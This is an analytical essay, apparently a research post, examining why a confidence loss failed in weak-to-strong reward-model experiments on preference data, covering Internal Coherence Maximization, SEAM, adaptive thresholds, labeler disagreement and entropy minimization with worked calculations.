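Wen and colleagues' base model reached 68 percent on Alpaca, which is the best evidence against the second explanation. The same kind of model was often no better than chance when it judged pairs one at a time. Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), instead looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together, without using human labels or a weak supervisor.

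ICM scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from the others:

U = k × Σ log P(label | example, all other labeled examples) − contradictions

The sum is high if all the labels seem to follow one rule that the model recognizes. The constant k, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts. Preference labels contradict each other if they call A better than B and also B better than A. Wen and colleagues use the example claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Marking both of these true and their reverses false gives a high score, because each label makes the other easier to predict.

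Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that already has a label, and lets the model predict the label with the other labeled examples in the prompt.
3. It fixes any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

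The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels. ICM can recover from a bad start because it revisits earlier labels. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tried starting the search with the model's zero-shot answers for every example, but the search often got stuck in a poor solution. The confidence loss may have had a similar problem, because it keeps a student close to its early answers. If those answers are close to guesses, a method can fail even though the model has useful knowledge that a better search would find. This comparison is an inference, since the two methods work differently and nobody has run them on the same preference data.

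ICM's lead over human labels on Alpaca is less certain than its lead over zero-shot prompting. The 2.5-point difference is about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Accuracy varied by less than a point between training runs, but that does not include sampling error from the choice of test pairs. If the two models disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, sampling error alone would give the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points. The human training labels also came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority vote of four, which put the student trained on human labels at a disadvantage.

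The researchers could not rule out that Llama had seen some of the benchmark data in pretraining. A second experiment avoided this problem because its data was not public. They used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant for comparison, using a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average when scored by the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained with ICM labels was better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

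This suggests that a large base model can judge responses well enough to train an assistant. The scores came from another reward model, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's standards more directly than agreement with users' preferences. Still, base models clearly contain more information about response quality than their single prompted answers show. For models of this size, the second explanation holds only in a narrower form, which is that the model's immediate judgments are a poor way to extract that information.

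Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and treated that one as preferred. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. The model alone can supply a preference that follows from the ordinary meaning of "helpful", but not the particular tastes of a group of labelers. ChatGPT's preference data probably contained some of both.

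### When a model's standards differ from a dataset's

SEAM, one of the methods Le and colleagues compared, gives the strong model's standards a larger role. The strong model writes rationales based on general principles, and the weak model reads the rationales before choosing each label.

When Le and colleagues trained a Llama student this way on HelpSteer3 prompts, it beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 on UltraFeedback, neither of which it had trained on. On HelpSteer3, it was 15.67 points worse than the supervisor. The student seemed to have learned something about quality that carried over to other datasets but conflicted with HelpSteer3's labels.

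The two gains are less impressive next to the other methods. The student trained with the confidence loss gained 8.06 and 7.64 points on the same two datasets and lost far less on HelpSteer3. The supervisor was also only 53 percent accurate on Anthropic Helpful, so it was easy to beat. Across all 24 transfer tests, SEAM students beat their supervisors 13 times and lost 11 times, with an average gain of 0.8 points, compared with 2.4 for naive training. On the datasets used for training, SEAM students fell below their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings.

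Le and colleagues' full results allow a more direct test of whether these students judged responses by standards that didn't come from their training labels. For each test dataset, they report the accuracy of three students, each trained on a different dataset in the same category. If students mainly learn their training labels, their accuracy should depend strongly on the training dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of the three.

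| Test dataset | Llama, naive | Llama, SEAM | Qwen, naive | Qwen, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 68.9–75.7 | 58.3–58.8 | 67.2–72.7 | 62.2–65.4 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 54.4–72.6 | 56.4–62.9 | 59.4–71.5 | 67.6–68.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.7–76.7 | 65.1–70.1 | 67.6–76.6 | 73.2–74.6 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 64.2–73.1 | 63.2–63.9 | 64.9–73.3 | 55.1–57.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8–95.7 | 93.4–95.3 | 88.8–93.0 | 91.3–93.4 |
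| RAIL | 79.2–90.2 | 83.3–88.0 | 83.3–88.8 | 78.8–81.2 |

The lowest and highest accuracy differ by an average of 8.5 points for naive students and 2.6 for SEAM students, so SEAM students seem to apply much the same standard whatever they trained on. The clearest example is the Qwen students on Anthropic Helpful, where training on that dataset's own prompts made almost no difference. Students with similar accuracy could still choose differently on individual pairs, but such similar accuracy across so many tests would be a strange coincidence if they didn't share a standard.

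The quality of the standard depends on the dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task is to pick the safer of two responses, the SEAM students trained on the dataset's prompts beat even the models trained on its true labels, by 4.6 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. General principles may be enough for that task. On Anthropic Harmless, the Qwen students were right only 55 to 57 percent of the time. HelpSteer3's labels come from several annotators who graded how much better one response was, and neither model's principles matched those labels well.

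A model's judgments of quality can therefore be stable yet differ from one dataset's labels, and on some questions those judgments are good. The low scores elsewhere have at least two possible causes. The strong model's principles may differ from what the labelers valued, or the weak model may have misread the rationales when choosing labels. Le and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the rationales separately from that of the choices.

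OpenAI's experiment could not have detected this kind of disagreement, because it measured reward models only by how often they matched the labelers' choices. If a student used a reasonable standard that differed from that of ChatGPT's labelers, it would have lost accuracy wherever the two standards favored different responses, and the confidence loss would have appeared to fail. To test whether this happened, researchers could collect the pairs on which the student and the human label disagree and ask new annotators to judge them without seeing the student's choice or the original label.

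## What changes when labels compare two responses

The third explanation for the failure is that the confidence loss does nothing or does harm on preference data, even when the student has good judgment. OpenAI's successes with the loss came on tasks where each example has its own right answer, whereas a preference label records only that one response beat another. Most of the arithmetic counts against this explanation. The exception is one way of ordering the pairs, which would have ruined the self-labels without affecting ordinary training.

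### Judging one answer or comparing two

When Burns and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into separate question-answer pairs, they kept as many correct as incorrect answers for each question. If one label still made up more than 55 percent of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two labels were equally common. The student judges each answer without seeing the alternatives, so it needs a cut-off between right and wrong that works across all questions.

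A reward model needs no such cut-off, because anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

This makes comparison the easier task in one respect. Suppose a model scores good responses one unit higher than bad ones on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. With the best cut-off, it classifies 69 percent of single responses correctly. When it compares a good response with a bad one, the average gap is still one unit and the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so it picks the better response 76 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a supervisor that ranks 62 percent of pairs correctly would classify only about 59 percent of single responses correctly.

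The comparison format therefore doesn't explain why accuracy on ChatGPT preference data was so low. Real pairs often contain two responses of similar quality, which are hard to rank but would also be hard to classify one at a time.

### The adaptive threshold on pairs

The adaptive threshold gives a self-label of 1 to exactly half of each batch. On language tasks this adds information, because the researchers had used the true labels to make half of the examples correct. If a student gives correct answers probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, and incorrect ones between 0.5 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 makes every self-label 1, and half of them are wrong. Moving the threshold to the median, 0.7, makes every self-label correct.

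On preference pairs, the share of labels that are 1 depends only on the order in which the code lists the responses. If the order is random, half of the labels are 1. Swapping a pair turns a prediction of p into 1 − p, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely, and the natural cut-off is already 0.5. Knowing that half of the labels are 1 doesn't help identify the better response. The student in the last example wouldn't need the correction either, because it would score both responses too high and the excess would cancel out in the comparison.

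Forcing an exact half split can even create errors. In a batch of 220 pairs, the size that Burns and colleagues used for reward modeling, the number of pairs whose second response is truly preferred has a standard deviation of √(220 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.4. Suppose that number is 117 and the student ranks every pair correctly. Only 110 pairs can get a self-label of 1, so the seven on which the second response has the narrowest lead wrongly get 0. If the weak label on one of them is 0.6 and α is 0.75, its target is 0.15 instead of the 0.9 that the correct self-label would have given.

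On average the split is off by about six pairs, so a perfect student would get 2.7 percent of its self-labels wrong, compared with 7 percent for the batches of 32 on language tasks, where the loss worked. A realistic student's accuracy would drop even less, because the threshold flips the self-labels the student is least sure of. If the student is right on 55 percent of those pairs, flipping them lowers the accuracy of its self-labels by about 0.3 points.

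Xu and colleagues used the same half-split rule on preference data, with batches of only 16. With pairs in random order, a perfect student would get the wrong self-label almost 10 percent of the time in batches that small. Even so, students trained with the confidence objective did slightly better than those trained with plain cross-entropy in all six comparisons on human judgments, so these labeling errors probably do little harm.

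### When the preferred response always comes first

HH-RLHF stores each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and a programmer could easily keep them in that order. This is harmless in naive training because swapping the two responses turns p into 1 − p and the weak label w into 1 − w, which leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. The reward model also can't learn to favor the first position, because it scores each response separately.

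With an adaptive threshold, the same convention makes exactly half of the self-labels wrong, no matter how good the student is. Every true label is now 0, but the threshold still sets half of the self-labels to 1. Suppose the supervisor and the student both give the second response a probability of 0.3, correctly favoring the first. If this prediction falls in the upper half of the batch and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student to favor the second response, even though both models were right.

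Estimating the share of 1s from the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues advised for unbalanced data, would reduce the damage but leave the loss useless. A supervisor with 62 percent accuracy would wrongly favor the second response on 38 percent of pairs. The threshold would therefore set 38 percent of the self-labels to 1, and the self-labels would be 62 percent accurate regardless of what the student knew. The remedy is to randomize the order of the responses or fix the threshold at 0.5.

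A partial imbalance causes errors in proportion to its size. If the preferred response came second in 60 percent of pairs, perhaps because the code listed the newer model's response second, a perfect student would get about 10 percent of its self-labels wrong under the half split.

There is no sign that OpenAI made an ordering mistake, though one would fit its result well, since it would leave the naive baseline intact and break the confidence loss only on preference data. Burns and colleagues defined the label so that it could be 0 or 1, which would be strange if the preferred response always came first. They did not say that the order was random, or which cut-off they used when they tried the loss on this data.

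Public implementations do not settle how the loss behaves on ordered pairs:

- Xu and colleagues paired the chosen and rejected responses and kept all of their datasets balanced between the two labels, which suggests that both orders occurred. However, they described the model's output as the probability that a single response is harmless or helpful. Read literally, this is a classifier of single responses, for which a half split would be appropriate.
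- The code that Burns and colleagues released handles yes-or-no classification, so its stored plot for Anthropic's preference data probably shows students that judged single responses as chosen or rejected, rather than students that compared pairs.
- The running-median cut-off that EleutherAI used was reasonable for its language datasets, but anyone who reused the code on pairs with the preferred response first would get wrong self-labels about half the time.

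### How self-labels change scores

The confidence loss applies to pairs unchanged. Let m be the second response's lead, r₂ − r₁, so that the student's prediction is σ(m), and let t be the usual blend of weak label and self-label. With a cut-off of 0.5, the self-label is 1 when m is above 0. The gradient pushes m up in proportion to t − σ(m), so on a single pair the lead settles at log(t ÷ (1 − t)). With a weak label of 0.8, naive training brings the lead to 1.4. With α at 0.75, the lead settles at 2.9 if the student already scores the second response higher. If the student scores the first response higher, even by only 0.1, that response's lead grows to 1.4. Self-labels therefore widen small differences already present in the student's scores.

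Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so widening the winner's lead does not by itself change accuracy on that pair. It can raise or lower accuracy on other pairs, because training widens a lead by strengthening the features that produced it. If the winning response led because it was longer, the reward model will favor length more strongly on every pair.

The same response can also appear in several pairs, because OpenAI's dialogs came with several candidate responses that labelers compared two at a time. A reward model that scores one response wrongly can therefore get every comparison involving it wrong. In the single-item format, a student that misjudges one answer produces only one wrong self-label.

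Suppose labelers prefer response A to B and B to C. The supervisor ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The student scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, but overrates C at 1.2, perhaps because C is long and fluent. The table shows what happens with α at 0.75 and a cut-off of 0.5. Each figure is for the response that labelers prefer, so a negative lead means the student ranks the pair incorrectly.

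| Pair | Weak label | Student's lead before | Self-label | Target | Student's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | +0.4 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.5 |
| A over C | 0.69 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | −1.1 |
| B over C | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | −2.6 |

The last column gives the scores that best fit the three targets together. The student can't match all of them exactly, because C's lead over B must equal C's lead over A plus A's lead over B. One wrong score produced two wrong self-labels, and training moved C much further ahead. Naive training on the same weak labels would have corrected the student's ranking, putting A ahead of B by 0.4 and B ahead of C by 0.4.

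The same effect can help just as much. If the supervisor had overrated C and the student had scored it correctly, the self-labels would have corrected two wrong weak labels at once. Shared responses therefore make errors cluster, but they don't make self-labels less accurate on average. If labelers compared all the pairs among four responses, each dialog would supply six pairs, and a batch of 220 pairs would cover only about 37 dialogs. Results would vary more from run to run, but they wouldn't be consistently worse.

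A supervisor's errors cluster in the same way, because it also computes its labels from scores. Its preferences therefore can't form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. If it overrates C, the student can reproduce all of the resulting errors by overrating C too, and no contradiction between labels would expose the mistake. In the single-item format, a supervisor may label two answers to the same question correct when only one can be, which shows that at least one label is wrong. The confidence loss doesn't check for such contradictions, but they could make a supervisor's errors harder for a student to copy. Their absence may be a disadvantage of pairs, though it would affect naive training as much as the confidence loss.

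### Whether the format can explain the failure

Since balancing made little difference on most language datasets, losing its benefit on preference pairs can't by itself account for the failure.

Balancing is still relevant, however. Burns and colleagues got negative results with other confidence losses when they left balancing out, probably because the classifier drifted toward giving the same answer to everything. A reward model that scores responses separately can't drift this way, because it gives a text the same score whether it comes first or second, so it can't favor the second response in every pair.

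The student could still drift toward a different simple rule, such as preferring the longer response. The adaptive threshold would not prevent this, because the longer response is equally likely to come first or second when the order is random, so the rule already splits the labels in half as the threshold requires. The threshold offers little protection on language tasks either, because a student that marks the longer half of the answers as correct also satisfies the half split.

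Lang and colleagues' result on BoolQ showed that training can fail without a pairwise format. If Xu and colleagues did train on pairs, their small gains suggest that the format doesn't always lead to failure either. Unless OpenAI's code had an ordering problem, the format was probably at most a minor cause. OpenAI could rule out an ordering problem by stating the order of the responses and the cut-off it used.

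### A controlled test of format

None of the experiments by Burns and colleagues, Xu and colleagues or EleutherAI compared the two formats on the same texts. Language data would suit such a test better than preference data, because an answer to a science question is right or wrong in either format, while a response that beats one alternative can lose to another and so has no definite label of its own. Researchers could take one correct and one incorrect answer to each question and present them either as two separate items or as one pair in random order.

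The two versions should use the same pretrained models, questions, number of passes through the data and schedule for α. They should also start with the same scores, which the researchers could arrange by using the vector for "1" minus the vector for "0" as the initial reward head.

The weak labels are harder to match across the two versions. One supervisor could label both, using the difference between its log-odds for the two answers as the score difference. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.55. If the answers are labeled separately, the label for the incorrect one is wrong. When they are compared, their log-odds are 0.41 and 0.20, so the supervisor gives the correct answer a 55 percent chance of being better, which is right but less confident. The conversion therefore changes both the accuracy and the confidence of the labels. Using a smaller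 supervisor for the pairs could make the accuracies match again. Flipping labels at random would be a poor substitute, because students overcome random errors more easily than a real supervisor's mistakes.

The pair version also has half as many labels for the same number of texts, so the researchers would need a second run with twice as many questions. They should measure every student by how often it scores the correct answer above the incorrect one, so that the results are on one scale.

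The basic experiment needs two students for each format, one trained with the confidence loss and one without. The students also need to be far larger than their supervisor, since otherwise the loss might not help in either format. If the loss helped equally in both, the third explanation would be wrong. If the benefit disappeared with pairs, repeating that run with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would show whether the adaptive threshold or the comparison itself was responsible.

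## Human disagreement and the low accuracy ceiling

The fourth explanation is that confidence is the wrong goal for a reward model because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. The confidence loss pushes every prediction toward 0 or 1. That suits a science question, which has a right answer even when the student is unsure of it. But if 60 percent of labelers prefer one response and 40 percent prefer the other, the correct prediction is 0.6, and a more confident one is worse. Labelers disagree about this much on many pairs. Even so, disagreement explains the narrow range of OpenAI's reward-model accuracies better than it explains the failure of the confidence loss.

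### How often people agree

Several teams measured agreement while collecting preference data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people compare summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected rankings of responses for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) covers a smaller set of 119 comparisons, about half between ChatGPT and an open model and the rest between two open models. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

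| Data | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, training data | Two labelers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, one model's outputs | Labeler and researcher | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, one model's outputs | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| Anthropic dialogues | Researcher and crowdworker | about 63% |
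| ChatGPT and open models | Two annotators, with half credit if one chose a tie | 72% |

Anthropic's figure is the lowest, even though Bai and colleagues had dropped every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. It comes from about 320 pairs, which they suspected were a poor sample. They let crowdworkers judge helpfulness by their own standards, whereas Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and gave them regular feedback.

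Newer datasets with several labels per pair show a similar amount of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators preferred different responses on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. *SHARD* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 for helpfulness, but from only 50 pairs.

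### What agreement implies about the ceiling

Burns and colleagues plotted reward-model accuracies from about 60 to 72 percent, so their best models were about as accurate as one InstructGPT labeler is at predicting another. The models may still have had room to improve, because a model can learn the majority view and so predict labels better than a labeler, who sometimes departs from that view.

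Let m be the share of labelers who prefer the more popular response in a pair. The best possible model always picks that response and matches a random labeler with probability m. Two random labelers agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

If labelers split in the same proportion on every pair, InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6 percent implies that the majority share, m, is 0.84, so the best model would be 84 percent accurate. At the other extreme, if labelers were unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate would be the same, but no model could exceed 72.6 percent accuracy. Any other mixture gives a limit between these two, provided that the labelers come from one pool and judge independently.

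Burns and colleagues gave no agreement rate for ChatGPT's preference data. If that rate was close to InstructGPT's, even a perfect model would have an error rate of 16 to 27 percent because of human disagreement. The best models in OpenAI's plot were wrong on about 28 percent of pairs, so disagreement could then account for anywhere from about three fifths to nearly all of their errors.

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two groups of people agree. On Anthropic's data, the models that Le and colleagues fine-tuned on the true labels were about 72 percent accurate, while researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63 percent of the time. The limit above doesn't apply to that 63 percent, because the two groups may have had different standards. Bai and colleagues also noted that about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80 percent of their data at one stage, so a model could learn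 those workers' habits.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Some disagreement is error. In the summarization study, researchers agreed with each other about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 percent on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, but some researchers may also have given way. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent, so the labelers did not all make the same mistakes.

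Differences in taste are more common with open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs by hand and found that over 75 percent of the disagreements involved individual preferences. Response length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Vague requests contributed to about a fifth in each sample, and errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent, respectively. These shares are rough because a disagreement could have several causes and the researchers agreed only moderately on which ones applied.

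Whether confidence can help depends on why labelers disagree. If some overlooked a factual error, a strong student might notice it and be right to be confident. But if they disagree about whether a gift recommendation should take 50 words or 350, there is no single right answer for a more capable student to find.

### Why overlap weakens entropy minimization

Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, had already explained why confidence helps on some tasks and not on others. They used a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled examples can show where the data forms separate groups, even though their classes are unknown. If each group is one class, the boundary between classes should run through the gap between groups. Penalizing uncertain predictions moves the boundary into that gap, because a boundary that cuts through a group makes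 predictions uncertain for the many examples near it.

When classes overlap, the same kind of example sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to the other. Grandvalet and Bengio measured this with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the class after seeing the example. For two classes, an example that belongs to the first with probability p contributes

H = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

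The entropy of a two-way label split is 0.69 nats for an even split, 0.67 for 60 to 40, and 0.20 for 95 to 5. As the classes overlap more, the true boundary runs through a region with many examples, and unlabeled examples provide less information about where it lies. A classifier still trained to reduce its uncertainty may move its boundary to a gap in the data that is unrelated to the classes.

They tested this on two round clusters of artificial data, varying the overlap so that even a perfect classifier would be wrong on 1 to 20 percent of examples. Unlabeled examples helped most when this unavoidable error was low. Across all settings, entropy minimization reduced the average error rate from 14.9 percent to 14.1, compared with 10.4 percent for a classifier that had every label. If ChatGPT's labelers agreed about as often as InstructGPT's, the unavoidable error on its preference data would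 be 16 to 27 percent, near or above the top of the range tested.

A useful gap is also unlikely because many preference pairs contain responses of similar quality, which puts them near the decision boundary. With the responses in random order, pairs are split evenly between the two sides of that boundary. Clear gaps are more likely to come from obvious differences, such as when one response is a refusal and the other is not. A confidence objective could therefore lead a student to rely too heavily on such differences, though nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

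Entropy minimization does not have to do harm on unsuitable data if researchers can lower its weight. In another test, Grandvalet and Bengio drew the true boundary through the middle of both clusters, so the gap between them was irrelevant. They chose the weight by cross-validation, testing each value on labeled examples held out from training. The chosen weights were close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labeled examples alone. A weak-to-strong experiment has no true labels for this purpose. Cross-validation on weak labels would favor the weight that made the student best at predicting its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

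### Confidence on a divided pair

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer the second response and the weak label is 0.6, which is exactly right. The student also leans toward the second response, so its self-label is 1. With α at 0.75, the target becomes

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9

Log loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the label a person actually gives. If the student predicts 0.6, its expected loss is

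−0.6 × log 0.6 − 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ 0.67

At 0.9 the expected loss rises to

−0.6 × log 0.9 − 0.4 × log 0.1 ≈ 0.98

Training toward the confident target would give the student a higher expected loss than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 0.5.

The same target helps if people mostly agree and only the supervisor is unsure. When 90 percent of people prefer the second response, raising its predicted probability from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the expected loss from 0.55 to 0.33. On a question with a definite answer, the same change lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.11 if the self-label is correct. The change lowers the expected loss only when more than about 77 percent of people prefer the second response.

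The confidence loss treats uncertain labels the same way whatever the cause of the uncertainty. Burns and colleagues found that weak labels were typically well calibrated on language tasks and chess, so labels of 0.6 were right about 60 percent of the time. On a science question, such a label reflects the supervisor's limited knowledge, and a stronger student may be able to work out the answer, but on a preference pair it may be an accurate estimate of how people are divided.

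### Why poor calibration need not lower accuracy

The example is a good argument against using confidence to estimate probabilities, but OpenAI measured accuracy. Whether the student predicts 0.6 or 0.9, it ranks the second response higher and agrees with 60 percent of labelers. If the confidence loss only strengthened preferences the student already had, it would worsen calibration without changing accuracy.

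Calibration would matter more if developers used the reward model to train an assistant. In the InstructGPT method, the assistant receives a reward for each response, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on their helpfulness data were very well calibrated, so they could read a score difference as the probability that people would prefer a response. Overconfident scores couldn't be read this way, but OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment stopped before training an assistant.

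Confidence on divided pairs can affect accuracy indirectly, by changing how much the student learns from them. When two responses have nearly equal scores, the push on the score difference is the target minus 0.5. Under naive training, a pair with a weak label of 0.6 gets a push of 0.1 and a pair with a label of 0.9 gets 0.4, so the first pair counts a quarter as much as the second. If the student favors the same response as the supervisor on both pairs, the confidence loss with α at 0.75 raises the targets to 0.9 and 0.975. This raises the pushes to 0.4 and 0.475, so the first pair now counts 84 percent as much as the second.

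The student would then learn from a dispute over length almost as strongly as from a clear difference in quality, which could change how it ranks other pairs. Some evidence suggests that uncertain pairs should count for less. Afzali and colleagues' assistants did worse when such pairs had more influence on training. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved a reward model less than high-confidence labels did, but including them still helped. Neither study tested the confidence loss, so the size of this effect on a weak-to-strong student is unknown.

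### Why a low ceiling does not mean a low PGR

Disagreement lowers the ceiling, but PGR measures progress relative to that ceiling. Suppose labels depart from the majority view at random on 20 percent of test pairs. A model that picks the majority's choice with probability a then matches the label with probability

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

If the supervisor, student and ceiling model match the majority on 70, 80 and 90 percent of pairs, their measured accuracies are 62, 68 and 74 percent. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the student's lead over the supervisor shrinks in the same proportion, from 10 points to 6, so PGR stays at 50 percent. Random disagreement could therefore narrow the accuracies to a range like the one OpenAI plotted without reducing PGR to 10 percent.

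Noisy labels would make improvements harder to detect. In this example, measuring PGR as precisely as with noiseless labels would take nearly three times as many test pairs. A small benefit from the confidence loss could therefore go undetected, which would fit the possibility that OpenAI saw no clear change rather than a decline.

Noisy test labels also make a student's independent judgment look worse than it is. In the agreement plots, naive reward models appeared to be right in roughly 52 to 58 percent of their disagreements with the supervisor. If the labels contain 20 percent random noise, the range would be 53 to 63 percent when measured against the majority view. The student would still have much less useful knowledge than on a language task that went well.

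Systematic differences between labelers could lower PGR. Ouyang and colleagues divided their InstructGPT labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6 percent. Learning particular labelers' habits therefore raised accuracy by about 3 points. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the ceiling model learns these habits from true labels, while the student can learn them only through its supervisor.

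If the supervisor is 62 percent accurate, the ceiling model is 70 percent accurate, and 3 of the 8 points between them come from habits that the supervisor missed, a student with a perfect general sense of quality would reach only 67 percent. Its PGR would be about 62 percent, and greater confidence in its own judgment would not recover the rest. That limit is still far above what OpenAI's students achieved.

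### Random errors and errors a student can learn

Random disagreement among human labelers affects a weak-to-strong student only indirectly, because the student trains on the supervisor's labels rather than on individual labelers' choices. The disagreement makes the supervisor less accurate and the test labels noisier. The weak labels contain the supervisor's own mistakes, which are consistent enough for a student to learn.

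In their experiment with simple classifiers on science questions, Burns and colleagues also combined random and systematic errors. They took a supervisor that the student could imitate perfectly and flipped some of its labels at random. The student was nearly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had averaged out the random errors but kept most of the systematic ones.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained students on several sets of artificial weak labels for language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real supervisor's. One set had its errors on the examples about which the ceiling model was least sure, which makes it the closest match to preference pairs on which people disagree. The students' results differed widely between sets, so we can infer little about how well a student can do from the fact that its supervisor is wrong on 38 percent of pairs.

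The course of training also suggests that the errors were learnable. Students trained with errors on random examples often kept improving throughout training, whereas OpenAI's large reward-model students began to get worse partway through.

Disagreement may still have made those mistakes easier to learn. When people's choices don't clearly reflect quality, a small supervisor may learn whatever weakly predicts those choices, such as length or formatting. A student can easily copy such a rule and then repeat it in its self-labels. Disagreement would then contribute to the failure through the supervisor's errors rather than through the confidence loss's push toward certainty. Burns and colleagues did not repeat these experiments on preference data, so this is a guess.

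### Results on datasets with clearer answers

If disagreement made the confidence loss fail, the loss should do better on preference datasets whose labels are easy to predict. Xu and colleagues later found the opposite pattern. The loss usually lowered accuracy on CAI-Harmless, where the labels were easy to predict, and raised it on HH-RLHF, where they were not. However, most of the changes were tiny, and CAI-Harmless left little room for improvement.

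In Le and colleagues' results, the loss had about the same effect on datasets with high and low accuracy ceilings. It changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, whose ceilings are near 90 percent, and by −0.6 points on the other four datasets, whose ceilings are between 71 and 79 percent. Accuracy is an imperfect substitute for human agreement, because a model can have trouble with pairs on which people agree. The students' small size advantage over their supervisors also limits what can be concluded from either study.

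### Reward models that represent disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so a small gap between two scores can mean that people see little difference between the responses or that they have strong, opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also gave fairly different scores to responses that annotators disagreed about. One of their models, trained on average HelpSteer2 ratings, separated the two responses by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, and still by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

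Their alternative predicts an average reward and a variance for each response. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve, and the area under each part of the curve gives the share of annotators expected to hold each view. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie. If the first response leads by 1 on average and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 84 percent of annotators should prefer the first response and almost none the second. If the standard deviation is 3, about 57 percent should prefer the first and 31 percent the second.

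Zhang and colleagues trained this model on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. It predicted preferences almost exactly as accurately as an ordinary reward model, at 66.4 percent against 66.3 on MultiPref and 68.4 against 68.3 on HelpSteer2. It was better at recognizing disagreement. Given one strongly divided pair and one with broad agreement, it would correctly identify the divided pair about 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary model did slightly worse than chance. A third design, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 65 percent on the same comparison on HelpSteer2 but was about 2 points less accurate at predicting preferences.

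Researchers could use predicted disagreement to decide where to apply the confidence loss. They could keep the self-label on pairs for which the model predicts broad agreement and use the weak label alone on the rest. At 58 to 65 percent, these predictions would put many pairs in the wrong group. Zhang and colleagues did not try them in weak-to-strong training.

MultiPref allows a more direct test because its four labels per pair show where people disagree. Researchers could train one student with self-labels on every pair, a second with self-labels only on unanimous pairs, and a third with no self-labels. If disagreement is the cause, the second student should do best. If the second does no better than the third, self-labels don't help even where people agree.
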